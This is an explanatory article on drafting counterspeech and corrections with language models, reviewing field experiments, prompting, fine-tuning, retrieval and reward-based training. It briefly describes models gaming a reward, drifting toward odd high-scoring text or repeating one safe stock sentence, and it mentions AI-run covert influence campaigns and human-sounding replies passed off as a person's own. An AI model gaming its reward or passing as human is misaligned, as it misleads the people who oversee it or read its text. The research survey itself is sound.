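# Using AI to draft persuasive and corrective messages for online discussion

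## What are intervention messages, and why draft them with AI?

An intervention message is a reply, note or private message that someone sends to change how an online discussion goes, or what its readers believe or do. Volunteers, charities, moderators and researchers have written these messages themselves for years. Some now leave part or all of the writing to a language model, an AI system that generates text from written instructions.

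In a discussion on a town's Facebook page about a planned hostel for refugees, a moderator might send one heated participant a simple intervention message in private: "You've posted eleven times in an hour. Could you give others some room?" Counterspeech is a narrower term for non-abusive replies that challenge hateful or abusive speech. If someone calls the refugees vermin, a neighbor might answer: "These are families with children. Please don't talk about them like that." In a correction, the writer points out that a claim is false or misleading and gives evidence: "The hostel won't cost each household $400. The town budget puts it at $3, on page 12." A persuasive message argues for a view or a course of action, whether or not anyone has posted anything hateful or false: "I opposed the last hostel too. Its children are the reason our school kept a second teacher, so I'm for this one."

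The categories overlap, since hateful posts often rest on a false claim. In a survey of 342 social media users, nearly all of them in the United States, fact-checking was the tactic that participants most often reported using against hate speech (70%), according to *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024). There is also disagreement about what counts as counterspeech. Among the definitions that The Future of Free Speech has compared, one from a Finnish child welfare league includes standing by the target of discrimination in everyday situations, while another covers only citizens' responses to hateful content. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), a review of 90 papers, reports that most researchers require the reply to be non-aggressive. Yet some of the classification schemes it covers list hostile replies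 as a type of counterspeech, which matters when someone trains a model on the labeled examples.

### Who sends them

Volunteers do much of this work, alone or in groups. One of the largest groups is #jagärhär, Swedish for "I am here", whose members coordinate their replies to hateful comments on Facebook. Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, notes that activists have copied it in more than a dozen countries, and that the German branch had over 39,000 members when researchers surveyed it for a 2020 paper. Campaign groups also run projects, such as Stop Hate Speech, which the Swiss women's organization alliance F started. UZH News reported that alliance F works with university researchers who test which replies help.

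Moderators sometimes use counterspeech to calm a thread before they have to delete anything. Professional fact-checkers publish verdicts on claims, but few readers look for them, so other users often have to post them in the discussion. Facebook has also run counterspeech campaigns with local communities. On X, Community Notes contributors write short notes on posts, and X shows a note publicly when raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

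Covert operators use the same techniques for other purposes. In *Threat and Remedy*, Rieger and Haim (2026) describe astroturfing, in which a hidden organizer imitates spontaneous public support, and the Doppelgänger campaign. Starting in 2022, the campaign put up dozens of websites that looked like trusted news outlets and mixed disinformation with copied stories. The operators appear to have used AI to create and run most of these sites. Investigators later linked the sites to a Russian company, the Social Design Agency.

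### Whom a message is supposed to reach

A reply to a hateful post has at least three possible audiences. The writer may want to change what the post's author thinks or does, keep bystanders (people who read without taking part) from drifting toward the author's view, or show the people under attack that they are not alone. Most counterspeakers whom Buerger's organization has interviewed write mainly for the hundreds or thousands of people who read along, rather than for the post's author.

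A message's success with one of these audiences is weak evidence of success with the others, and sometimes the effects run in opposite directions. The same correction can help the people who witness it and worsen the behavior of the person corrected. Bode and Vraga (2025), in *Observed correction*, argue for correcting people in public because of the benefit to witnesses. Mosleh, Martel, Eckles and Rand studied the people being corrected, in this case 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. MIT News reported that after a correction, these users retweeted news of lower quality and with a stronger partisan slant, and their retweets contained more toxic language.

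Factual rebuttals of hate have had similarly mixed effects. In one experiment that Chung and colleagues review, counterspeech that corrected false information made participants more inclined to see violence as legitimate. In another, whose participants belonged to the attacked group, factual counterspeech supported them and made them less likely to respond with hate.

Bystanders are harder to influence than the volunteers' priorities might suggest. *Tackling hate speech online*, a 2025 experiment with 250 UK adults, compared four types of counterspeech and reported no overall effect on what bystanders intended to do next. In an earlier laboratory study covered in Buerger's review, 180 participants read a discussion thread and added a comment. Their comments were less hostile when the researchers had removed the extreme posts beforehand, but counterspeech in the thread made no significant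 difference.

Changes in behavior, changes in belief and readers' ratings of a message are also different outcomes. A person who deletes a post may still believe what it said. Behavior can also be hard to interpret. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) sorts people who post hate into those who return to the conversation with more hate, those who return without it, and those who do not return. Someone who does not return may be chastened, bored or busy in another thread. Many evaluations of counterspeech measure whether it is coherent, relevant and inoffensive, and *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025) criticizes their assumption that a well-formed reply is therefore effective.

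### Experiments before language models

Researchers tested short, standardized replies on real users well before AI could write a new one for each post. Three Twitter experiments stand out because they randomly assigned users and then tracked their behavior.

For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for white men who had aimed an anti-black slur at another user. Munger kept the 242 who regularly used offensive language and did not seem to be joking with a friend. A control group received no message. The rest all received the same sentence, reminding them that harassment hurts real people, from an account with a cartoon avatar. The avatar had white or black skin, and the account had either a handful of followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

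Only the white avatar with many followers made a statistically significant difference. Over the next week, the men it wrote to used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. The gap was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer detect an effect. Munger counted men whose accounts had disappeared as having stopped using the slur. Assuming they had carried on as before gave slightly smaller estimates. Among the 84 men who showed a real name or photograph, a message from the black avatar with few followers backfired, increasing use of the slur by 0.28 a day in the first week. That result is suggestive at best, because each condition had roughly 50 men, and far fewer after this split.

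In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues instead kept the sender neutral and varied the words. Their 1,350 subjects had all posted xenophobic or racist tweets. One group received an appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". A second group received a reminder that friends and family could see the tweet, and a third received a picture of an animal with a caption telling them to stop tweeting. A control group got no reply.

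Only empathy had consistent effects, and they were small. It made users 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet, or 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much users typically differ). Over four weeks, they also sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets, a drop of 0.10 standard deviations. After the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes, the deletion result just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance (p = 0.053), and the drop in xenophobic tweets was further from significance. Users in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly. Perhaps the reply led some people to tweet less without much change in what they tweeted.

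Much of the same team then ran a larger experiment on 2,102 Twitter users, most of them probably in the United States, between November 2021 and January 2022 (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*). Three of their four messages asked for a change of perspective. One invited the tweet's author to imagine reading it as a member of the targeted group, another asked the author to recall being attacked on Twitter, and a third passed on the experience of a friend or colleague from that group. The fourth simply disapproved of the language.

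In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted the tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who received a perspective message. This increase of 0.14 standard deviations remained significant after adjustment (p = 0.012). Among users who received plain disapproval, 6.6% deleted the tweet, which was not significantly different from the control group. Tweets that drew a perspective message also got fewer likes, averaging 0.9 against 2.0, but part of that gap comes from the deletions because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes. The share of xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks did not fall significantly, and the three kinds of perspective message did not differ reliably from one another.

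A single reply from a stranger can get a few more people to delete a hateful post. The evidence that it changes what they post afterward is weaker, and none of the three experiments measured beliefs. It is also unclear how widely the advice to appeal to empathy applies. In a Reddit study that Chung and colleagues summarize, empathy, disapproval and appeals to a general norm all reduced verbal aggression, but empathy reduced it least. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found the least subsequent hate after people simply stated an opinion without insults. But the analysis is observational, and people may choose to state plain opinions in threads that were already calmer.

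### Why automate the writing

It took about 28 perspective messages to produce one additional deletion, based on Gennaro and colleagues' figures. When each message has such a small effect, the effort needed to write it matters a great deal.

The first difficulty is time, because there is so much to answer. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a German survey in which 45% of people aged 16 and over, and 69% of those under 25, had experienced hatred online. Another study found that only a quarter of Germans who saw hate speech had stepped in. Mun and colleagues interviewed ten experienced activists, one of whom described spending up to two hours just looking for posts worth answering. Rieger and Haim warn that AI-generated hate can quickly exceed what individuals are able to answer.

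The work is also unpleasant. Counterspeakers read abuse for hours, usually unpaid, and some belong to the groups under attack. They face retaliation too. Of the 418 replies Gennaro and colleagues received to their messages, 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the researchers' accounts. Those accounts were invented, but volunteers usually receive such replies under their own names.

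Mun and colleagues asked their survey participants why they had seen hate speech and not responded:

| Reason | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A response would have no impact | 73% |
| People might get angry or send hateful messages | 31% |
| Did not know what to say | 22% |
| Did not have enough time | 21% |
| Did not know how to say it | 17% |

A drafting tool can help with the last three. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention*, start from the same problem, that bystanders often lack the confidence, strategies or language to respond. But the most common reason by far for not replying was doubt that it does any good, and writing faster does not resolve that doubt. A draft also does not protect the person who posts it, so some participants wanted the AI to speak in their place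 rather than help them write.

### Three degrees of automation

A language model writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The prompt is the instructions and material it receives for one piece of writing. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), for instance, one prompt contains the hateful claim, a charity's writing guidelines and an article, along with instructions to act as a charity worker and write a two-sentence reply using only facts from the article. Retrieval means looking up documents or examples and adding them to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the wanted kind of text, such as replies by experienced counterspeakers.

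A model can do some or all of the work of writing a reply. In co-writing, a person and a model write the text together, and the person decides what to post. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026) describes a browser tool for this, in which users enter their own ideas and the model offers three suggestions that they can edit. In drafting with human review, the model writes the whole reply and a person approves, changes or rejects it. This saves more time than co-writing, but the person is editing an argument they didn't write. In automatic posting, software finds a post, a model writes the reply, and the reply is posted without anyone reading it first.

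People disagree about how much of the work to hand over to AI, and their views seem to depend on experience. The activists in Mun and colleagues' interviews wanted AI to make their own work more efficient, and some welcomed help with finding hate speech as long as they controlled everything after that. The wider public was more comfortable with handing over the task, and 66% liked the idea of a bot that replies with relevant facts. Schmidt and Koch worry that full automation may weaken people's sense of voice and responsibility.

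Munger and Hangartner et al. both call their Twitter accounts "bots", but people operated those accounts and the messages followed scripts. Field tests of replies that a model writes for each post came later.

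## How does a language model draft a reply to a post?

Suppose a parent writes on a town's discussion page: "Don't take your kids to the town pool. They're putting in double the legal limit of chlorine. My daughter's eyes were red for hours." The claim about the limit is false. (The example is invented, including the test results and health advice used below.) Anyone who wants a language model to draft a correction has to decide what to give the model besides the post, and whether to train it further first.

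Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, put the task into a formula. They number the messages in a discussion in the order people posted them. For message mᵢ, in their case a toxic comment, the system writes the message that comes next:

reply = G(mᵢ, Cᵢ)

G, the generator, is the language model and its instructions. Cᵢ, the context, is everything the model receives about the situation apart from the post. The formula works equally well for a false claim. Most earlier systems had no Cᵢ, so the model wrote its reply from the post alone. A contextualized reply is written for a particular post, conversation or user rather than being a fixed text, though Cima and colleagues use the term only for replies that also draw on Cᵢ.

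### What can go into the context

Some posts make no sense without the earlier messages in the thread, but including those messages also gives a model more to misread. One comment in Cima and colleagues' data reads "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha". Given the preceding conversation, their model generated a reply requesting that the writer not insult the people of Saskatchewan. The name evidently came from the thread, but the reply seems to have treated an insult to one person as an insult to the whole province.

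The prompt can describe a community's rules and tone. Alternatively, developers can fine-tune the model on the community's own posts, which helps its replies fit in but can also teach it the community's bad habits.

A user's past posts show what they care about and how they write. Cima and colleagues used posts from across Reddit, and they list privacy and behavioral profiling among the risks. People may dislike learning that a stranger's reply draws on what they wrote in a different forum.

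Retrieved documents supply facts that the model lacks or might get wrong, but an outdated or irrelevant one can spoil the reply. Some systems also add notes about the post to the prompt. The most detailed prompt in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) states the stereotype behind a hateful post, whether the post expresses it openly, and how much of the targeted group the stereotype is supposed to describe.

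### Prompting alone

The simplest method is to give an existing model the post and an instruction. For the pool, the whole prompt might be:

> Here is a post from our town's discussion page. Write a short, polite reply that corrects the false claim in it. Post: "Don't take your kids to the town pool. They're putting in double the legal limit of chlorine. My daughter's eyes were red for hours."

A weak draft would look something like this:

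> I understand your concern for your daughter's health, but it's important to rely on credible sources before sharing information, so that our community stays informed. Public pools follow strict safety standards.

The draft contains nothing about this pool, because the model had no information about it. The sentence about safety standards is a guess, and the rest is a lecture to a worried parent.

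In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) found similar problems when Meta's Llama 2 answered hateful Reddit posts. Its replies were often long and full of stock phrases. One Reddit user had written, in very crude terms, that they would not help a feminist who supported immigration even if she were on fire. The model's reply objected to ignoring the well-being of people with different political views but did not address the misogyny.

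Models also choose different strategies from people. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, collected 853 pairs of offensive Twitter comments on news stories and the replies that people had posted. They then used GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, to answer the same kind of comment from the same collection, and annotators sorted the replies by strategy. These were the main ones:

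| Strategy | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Humor and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Presenting facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Denouncing the comment as hateful | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Asking a question back | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5% | 7.9% |

Annotators often disagreed about which strategy a reply used, so the smaller differences between the model's replies and the human ones mean little. But the model's replies were clearly friendlier, less funny and less likely to include questions, and they were more than twice as long. When evaluators imagined that they had written the offensive comment, 77.4% said the model's reply would convince them more easily than the human one. People who actually wrote such comments may be harder to convince.

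Putting examples in the prompt can make replies more varied. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, up to ten examples, each with a comment, a strategy and the human reply. Five examples worked best, raising a variety score to 0.79, from 0.67 when the prompt named a strategy without examples. But an automatic classifier's confidence that the replies were counterspeech fell from 0.74 to 0.53. Imitating the examples has a drawback because they came from real Twitter users, some of whom were hostile.

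The researchers also tried adding the news story's headline, which again made replies more varied but not necessarily more informative. One reply they present as an improvement urged a commenter to focus on "the facts and science" about COVID-19 without giving any.

### Fine-tuning on human replies

Fine-tuning puts the examples into the model itself. *Counter Hate Speech in Social Media* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the usual training goal:

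maximize Σ log p(r | c), summed over all pairs (c, r) in the dataset

Here c is a conversation, r is a person's reply to it, and p(r | c) is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the human replies more probable. The formula doesn't include what happened after someone posted the reply, so a model trained on dull replies learns to write dull replies.

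Crowd workers wrote much of the available training data for pay. Song and colleagues found that these workers often used templates such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable". On a five-point scale for how specifically a reply addressed the post, the workers' replies had a median score of 2.5, while replies that Reddit users had written voluntarily often scored 4 or 5.

Fine-tuning made the model sound more human. Two research assistants tried to tell machine-written replies from human ones, and Song and colleagues measured their accuracy with an F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. The assistants scored about 0.95 on replies from the other methods, but only 0.55 on those from the fine-tuned model. The drawback is that a machine's reply is easier to pass off as a person's own when it sounds human.

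### Looking up facts first

Neither method tells the model anything about last week's chlorine levels, but retrieval can.

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) describes a system that answers hate speech using 32,792 documents from United Nations and European Union sources, split into about 3.2 million paragraphs. For each hateful post, the system finds the three closest paragraphs. The researchers tried three search methods. One looks for shared words, and the other two turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so a post about "foreigners" can match a paragraph about "migrants". A language model then summarizes the paragraphs and uses the summaries to write a reply of at most two sentences. In a test on 80 posts, skipping the summaries increased the length of the replies from 54 to 174 tokens (words or pieces of words).

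Damo and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to rate replies to ten hateful posts. With retrieval, the volunteers judged GPT-4o-mini's replies effective 191 times out of 260, compared with 148 without it. The average rating for factual content rose from 1.89 to 2.41 on a three-point scale, while relevance hardly changed. Across all four models tested, volunteers who belonged to a group under attack rated 43% of replies effective without retrieval and 68% with it. For the other volunteers, the figures were 53% and 71%. The test was small, and the volunteers read each reply outside any real discussion. Damo and colleagues also warn that the formal language of official documents may not suit social media.

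Other systems use retrieval to respond to false claims. *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (2024) describes one that searches scientific documents in two stages. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) describes another that uses separate steps to summarize the evidence, write the reply, and revise it to be clearer, more polite and under 120 words.

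For the pool, a search of local records might turn up the pool's test log and a page from the county health office. The new prompt could then be:

> Write a reply to the post below in no more than 60 words. Use only the facts under "Evidence". Do not question what the parent saw or scold them.
>
> Post: "Don't take your kids to the town pool. They're putting in double the legal limit of chlorine. My daughter's eyes were red for hours."
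>
> Evidence: (1) The pool's test log for last week lists chlorine levels between 1.6 and 2.1 mg per liter. The legal limit is 3 mg per liter. (2) The county health office says red eyes after swimming usually come from chlorine that has mixed with sweat and urine.

A better draft might read:

> Sorry about your daughter's eyes. The pool's log has chlorine between 1.6 and 2.1 last week, and the limit is 3. The county says red eyes usually come from chlorine mixing with sweat and pee, so it's worth telling the lifeguards how bad it was.

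This draft answers the claim with a number the parent can check and offers another explanation for the red eyes. Someone still has to make sure the log covers the day the girl went swimming.

### Choosing among drafts and training toward an outcome

A model can produce a different reply each time it runs, so developers can generate several drafts and keep the best. They need some way to decide which is best. Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, tried to predict how the conversation would continue. They took real Reddit threads in which someone had answered a hateful comment, and scored what came next:

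incivility = 0.8 × U − 0.2 × V

Hong and colleagues calculated U by taking the square root of each user's number of uncivil comments and adding up the results. V is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, a pile-on counts for more than one persistent troll. Nine rude comments add 3 to U if one person writes them all, and 9 if nine people write one each. They then trained a classifier to predict, from a hateful comment and a reply to it, whether the incivility that followed would be low, medium or high.

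They used the classifier in two ways. In the first, Llama 2 wrote five or ten drafts and the classifier picked one. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a reply, receives a numerical reward, and goes through an adjustment that makes high-reward replies more likely. A reply earned 2 points for predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high, minus a penalty:

R = r − β × KL

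Here r is the number of points, and KL measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the original model. β sets how strong the penalty is for that movement. Without the penalty, training can drift toward strange text that scores well. Other researchers use other rewards. For example, *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024) averages scores for the reply's stance toward the post, the quality of its argument and its lack of toxicity.

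Hong and colleagues' classifier and their two human raters came to nearly opposite conclusions:

| Method | Replies predicted to lead to low incivility | Replies that raters judged likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | Not rated |
| Prompt that states the goal | 54% | Not rated |
| Prompt that states the goal, best of 10 drafts | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
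| Fine-tuning on expert-based replies | 23% | 80% |

The same classifier chose the drafts and scored them, so the 86% is less impressive than it looks. A second classifier predicted whether the hateful commenter would return without posting more hate. By that measure, choosing the best of ten drafts raised the success rate only from 49% to 55%. Nobody posted any of the replies, so all these outcomes are predictions.

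The human ratings are also limited, since two graduate assistants judged only 50 replies per method. But their low ratings of the prompted replies are understandable, because some were written as essays, letters or scripts for several speakers.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model repetitive. When Song and colleagues tested Hong and colleagues' method, the replies were very polite but scored a median of 1.5 out of 5 for specificity. Many included the sentence "I encourage you to strive for inclusivity, empathy, and respect for all people." If a safe sentence like this earns a good reward under almost any post, training does little to encourage more varied replies.

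### Comparing 36 versions

Cima and colleagues compared many of these choices in one study. They built 36 versions of the system from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some versions received up to two earlier messages from the thread, and some received ten of the user's past comments or a summary of twenty. They also fine-tuned some versions on one or both of two counterspeech datasets, and for some of these they added ordinary exchanges from political forums on Reddit to the training data. Every version answered the same 128 toxic comments from five forums about US politics.

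That produced 4,608 replies, too many for people to rate, so the researchers ranked the versions with automatic scores and chose seven for human evaluation. One was the baseline, which received only the toxic comment and had no fine-tuning. The other six were the highest- and lowest-ranked versions in three categories: adapted to the conversation or community, personalized to the user, and both. The researchers took 20 typical replies from each of the seven.

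One group of 2,444 raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply. A second group of 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the user. Both groups scored the replies from 1 to 5 for relevance, suitability as counterspeech, truthfulness and how likely they were to be AI-written. They also scored how likely each reply was to get the comment's author to return and respond civilly, and to make the whole conversation more civil.

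Giving the model context helped modestly. In the first group, the model that received both earlier messages and the user's past comments beat the baseline on suitability and on persuading the comment's author. In the second group, the model that received only earlier messages beat the baseline on persuading the author. Most of the other advantages of these two versions were not statistically significant. The four fine-tuned versions did significantly worse than the baseline on almost every measure, although raters found them less artificial.

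The main problem was that the fine-tuned models often stopped acting like moderators. Cima and colleagues checked whether each reply contained any sign of moderation, such as a request to the user or an appeal to a norm. Given earlier messages and user history, the model without fine-tuning always included one. A fine-tuned model given the same input included none in 90.6% of its replies. Its whole reply to one comment about political slogans was "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

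The training data can explain the difference between the two models, but an overload of context cannot, since both had the same input. One of the counterspeech datasets, MultiCONAN, contains arguments that rebut hateful claims without addressing the person who made them. Of the Reddit exchanges, 19% were toxic by the standard that the researchers had used to select the 128 comments. One version trained on both sources wrote toxic replies 13.3% of the time. The researchers showed raters only typical replies, which excluded these extreme ones, so the ratings probably understate the damage.

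Cima and colleagues conclude that putting context in the prompt is safer than training it into the model. That fits their results, but Hong and colleagues' raters preferred fine-tuning to prompting. The results may differ because Cima and colleagues told the model to act as a moderator and write a brief reply, which would have prevented the essays and letters. Cima and colleagues' raters may also have been rewarding a familiar style. About 90% of the replies from models without fine-tuning contained a stock moderation phrase, and these models received the highest scores for artificiality.

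The ratings measure how persuasive people expected a reply to be. No rater reported a change of mind, and none of the people who wrote the toxic comments saw the replies. In a field experiment on Twitter/X that Cima and colleagues discuss, contextualized replies backfired, while a generic warning reduced hateful posting. The raters also barely agreed with one another, averaging 0.004 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With thousands of raters, the averages can still distinguish a better version from a worse one, but one person's rating is a poor guide to the quality of a particular reply.

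The model, Llama 2, was also old. Meta released it in 2023, and models have improved a lot since then. Cima and colleagues repeated part of the study with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but they used only automatic scores, which turned out to be a poor substitute for human judgment.

### Why the automatic scores disagreed with people

The two versions that raters liked best were among the worst in the automatic ranking. Most of the automatic scores relied on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. The definitions help explain what went wrong:

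- Relevance was the overlap between the reply and the toxic comment, so repeating the insult could raise the score.
- Diversity was 1 minus the average overlap between replies from the same version. A series of unrelated remarks does well.
- Adaptation was 1 minus the overlap with the baseline's reply. A version could score well by being different from the baseline, even if it was worse.

Another score rewarded short words and sentences. A fine-tuned model that writes brief, odd replies can therefore score higher than one that writes careful requests for civility that are similar to each other.

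Cima and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are exact opposites. The two groups of raters mostly agreed on the order of the seven versions (τ = 0.62). The ROUGE-based ranking was almost unrelated to the first group's (−0.05) and negatively correlated with the second group's (−0.43). BERTScore compares the meaning of texts rather than their exact words, but its ranking was even further from the second group's (−0.71), with 18 of the 21 possible pairs of versions in the opposite order. Another selection of versions could give different figures, because there were only seven and the researchers had picked six of them from the extremes of the automatic ranking.

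Damo and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem when they used ROUGE and a similar measure, BLEU, to compare each machine-written reply with a reference reply from an existing dataset. Retrieval slightly lowered both scores, even though the volunteers preferred the replies that used it. A reply that includes a new fact will look less like a reference that lacks that fact.

A language model also judged the replies. It chose GPT-4o-mini's replies with retrieval in 4,223 of 5,003 comparisons. The volunteers favored the same approach, but the correlation between the judge's assessments and their ratings was never higher than 0.40.

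## How do people and models share the writing?

Suppose a woman whose grandmother came to the town as a refugee wants to answer a neighbor's post calling refugees vermin. If she pastes the post into a chatbot and copies out the reply, it won't mention her grandmother, because the model has no information about her. If she instead writes two rough sentences about her grandmother and asks for help with the second, the reply will still be mostly her own writing.

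The design of a co-writing tool makes one of these outcomes more likely. The tool can show suggestions whenever the writer pauses, as email autocomplete does, or only when she clicks a button. It can require her to enter some ideas before it shows her anything. It can offer one draft or several, and let her rework the whole text or only a sentence she selects. It can also post the result for her or leave that to her.

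### What counterspeakers want and fear

Mun and colleagues identified four groups of barriers: resources, training, impact and personal harm. Their participants wanted AI to help with all four, but they worried about whether the replies would be authentic, how much control they would keep and how well the tools would work.

*Behind the Counter*, a study by Ping and colleagues of why people do or don't write counterspeech, found similar doubts, according to a summary in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (Ding, Ping and colleagues, 2025). People hesitated to use replies written entirely by AI because they would lose their personal voice, and using ChatGPT made them feel less ownership of the result. Some also thought AI could ease the emotional burden of answering hate and help them put their thoughts into words.

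Researchers rarely involve people with a stake in the work when they build counterspeech systems. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 computer-science publications and classed only ten as consulting, or possibly including, them. In 26 of the 74, the researchers or other academics labeled or evaluated the replies.

### CounterQuill: learn first, write last

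Ding and colleagues designed CounterQuill to teach people how to write counterspeech, so users start by reading short explanations of hate speech, its effects and ways to answer it, with an emphasis on empathy. They then take a four-question quiz before they write anything.

In the brainstorming stage, users mark which words in a hateful post identify its target and which are dehumanizing. The software then shows them a reference answer for comparison. Next, they write down what stereotypes the post implies and how it might affect the target's sense of safety, belonging or self-esteem. The AI comments on these answers and suggests ways to argue back, and users save whatever they find useful as notes.

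The co-writing stage begins with a draft based on the user's answers, already in the text box. Users can select any part of it and have the AI correct the grammar, make the tone more empathetic or work in something from their notes. If they don't like a suggestion, they can ask for another.

Twenty people tried CounterQuill and took an average of 41 minutes to answer one post. In interviews, 14 said they felt the reply was their own, mainly because they could keep their own wording and change it piece by piece. Eight said they had first reacted to hate speech with anger or frustration, and 16 said the brainstorming questions had made their response more thoughtful and empathetic.

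The interviews came right after a lesson on the value of empathy, which may have influenced the answers. The study also had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot. Ding and colleagues argue that the extra time builds lasting skills, but a single session can't show whether anyone retained them.

### A faster tool that took longer

Schmidt and Koch put their tool in a browser window so that people don't have to leave the discussion. The user pastes in the hateful comment and must add some ideas, wording or a personal perspective. The user then chooses a role (the target of the comment, another member of the targeted group, or an ally), a familiar or formal style, and a length.

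The software then searches Multitarget CONAN, a collection of 5,003 hateful posts with replies, for the five posts most similar to the comment. It adds these posts and their replies to the prompt as examples, and Meta's Llama 3.3 writes three suggestions. The user picks one, edits it and copies it into the discussion; the software never posts anything.

Schmidt and Koch tested the tool on ten people aged 23 to 32, whom they recruited through their own contacts. Each person chose three of eight hateful posts and answered them without help, then answered the same three with the tool. About a week later, four other participants rated each reply from 1 to 5:

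| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.11 | 3.98 |
| Lack of toxicity | 3.87 | 4.20 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.28 |
| Specificity | 3.69 | 3.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.29 | 3.60 |
| Writing time | 2.52 minutes | 3.88 minutes |

Everyone used the tool second, so the higher ratings may be due only to making a second attempt at the same reply. The raters also agreed little with one another (scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement).

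Schmidt and Koch expected the tool to save time, but nine of the ten participants took longer with it. The order of the two rounds can't easily explain this, because practice should have made people faster. Participants may have spent the extra minute or so comparing drafts, editing or learning the interface.

A slower tool could still be worthwhile if it led more people to reply. However, four participants became more willing to post their replies under their own names, two became less willing and four didn't change, and nobody posted anything.

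### When the writer is angry

The ratings differed most on empathy, one of the default guidelines in Schmidt and Koch's prompt. The prompt gave these guidelines priority over what the user wrote. When participants wanted a sarcastic, judgmental or fact-based reply, the suggestions often didn't reflect that.

One participant objected to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from", saying, "No, I don't understand." Such phrases could seem fake or dismissive, particularly to people who belonged to the targeted group. But another participant, who admitted to being "not really nice" on social media, welcomed the gentler tone, worrying that angry replies reflected badly on the targeted group.

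Some evidence supports empathy as a default, since Hangartner and colleagues' empathetic replies led a few more people to delete racist tweets. But that result concerns people who write hateful posts. Many counterspeakers write for bystanders or for the people under attack, who may not want to see an attacker treated with understanding.

A tool can also rule out abusive replies without requiring users to sympathize with the abuser. Schmidt and Koch suggest letting users choose among several non-toxic approaches, such as correcting facts, expressing disapproval, asking questions, showing solidarity with the targets or using restrained humor. All five participants they interviewed wanted a wider range of styles.

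### What AI aids did to a discussion

In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) tested writing aids in live discussions on milder subjects than hate speech. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a Reddit-like site. Each group had three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had one of four aids based on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

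All four aids made comments longer. Comments averaged about 29 words with the chat assistant, compared with 19 in the groups without AI. Møller and colleagues report a greater volume of content, but the increase they show is in the length of comments, not the number. The conversation starters also made participation more even within groups.

None of the aids improved people's opinion of what they read. Participants with the chat assistant or the conversation starters rated other people's comments less informative and lower in quality than participants without AI did. "Dislike" reactions increased with all four aids. People also gave lower ratings to the replies they received, except in the groups with ready-made replies. After the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics, only the drop for conversation starters was statistically significant.

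Copying doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least for the chat assistant, because only 13–16% of comments in those groups directly overlapped with its text. Suspicion may have contributed, since participants who had AI tools had reason to wonder whether others were using them too. They guessed that about 40% of the others in their group were using AI, while participants in groups without AI tools guessed 14%.

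People who used the ready-made replies chose an agreeing reply 49% of the time and a disagreeing one 21% of the time. If people answering hateful posts have the same preference, a tool that offers every stance may not produce much counterspeech.

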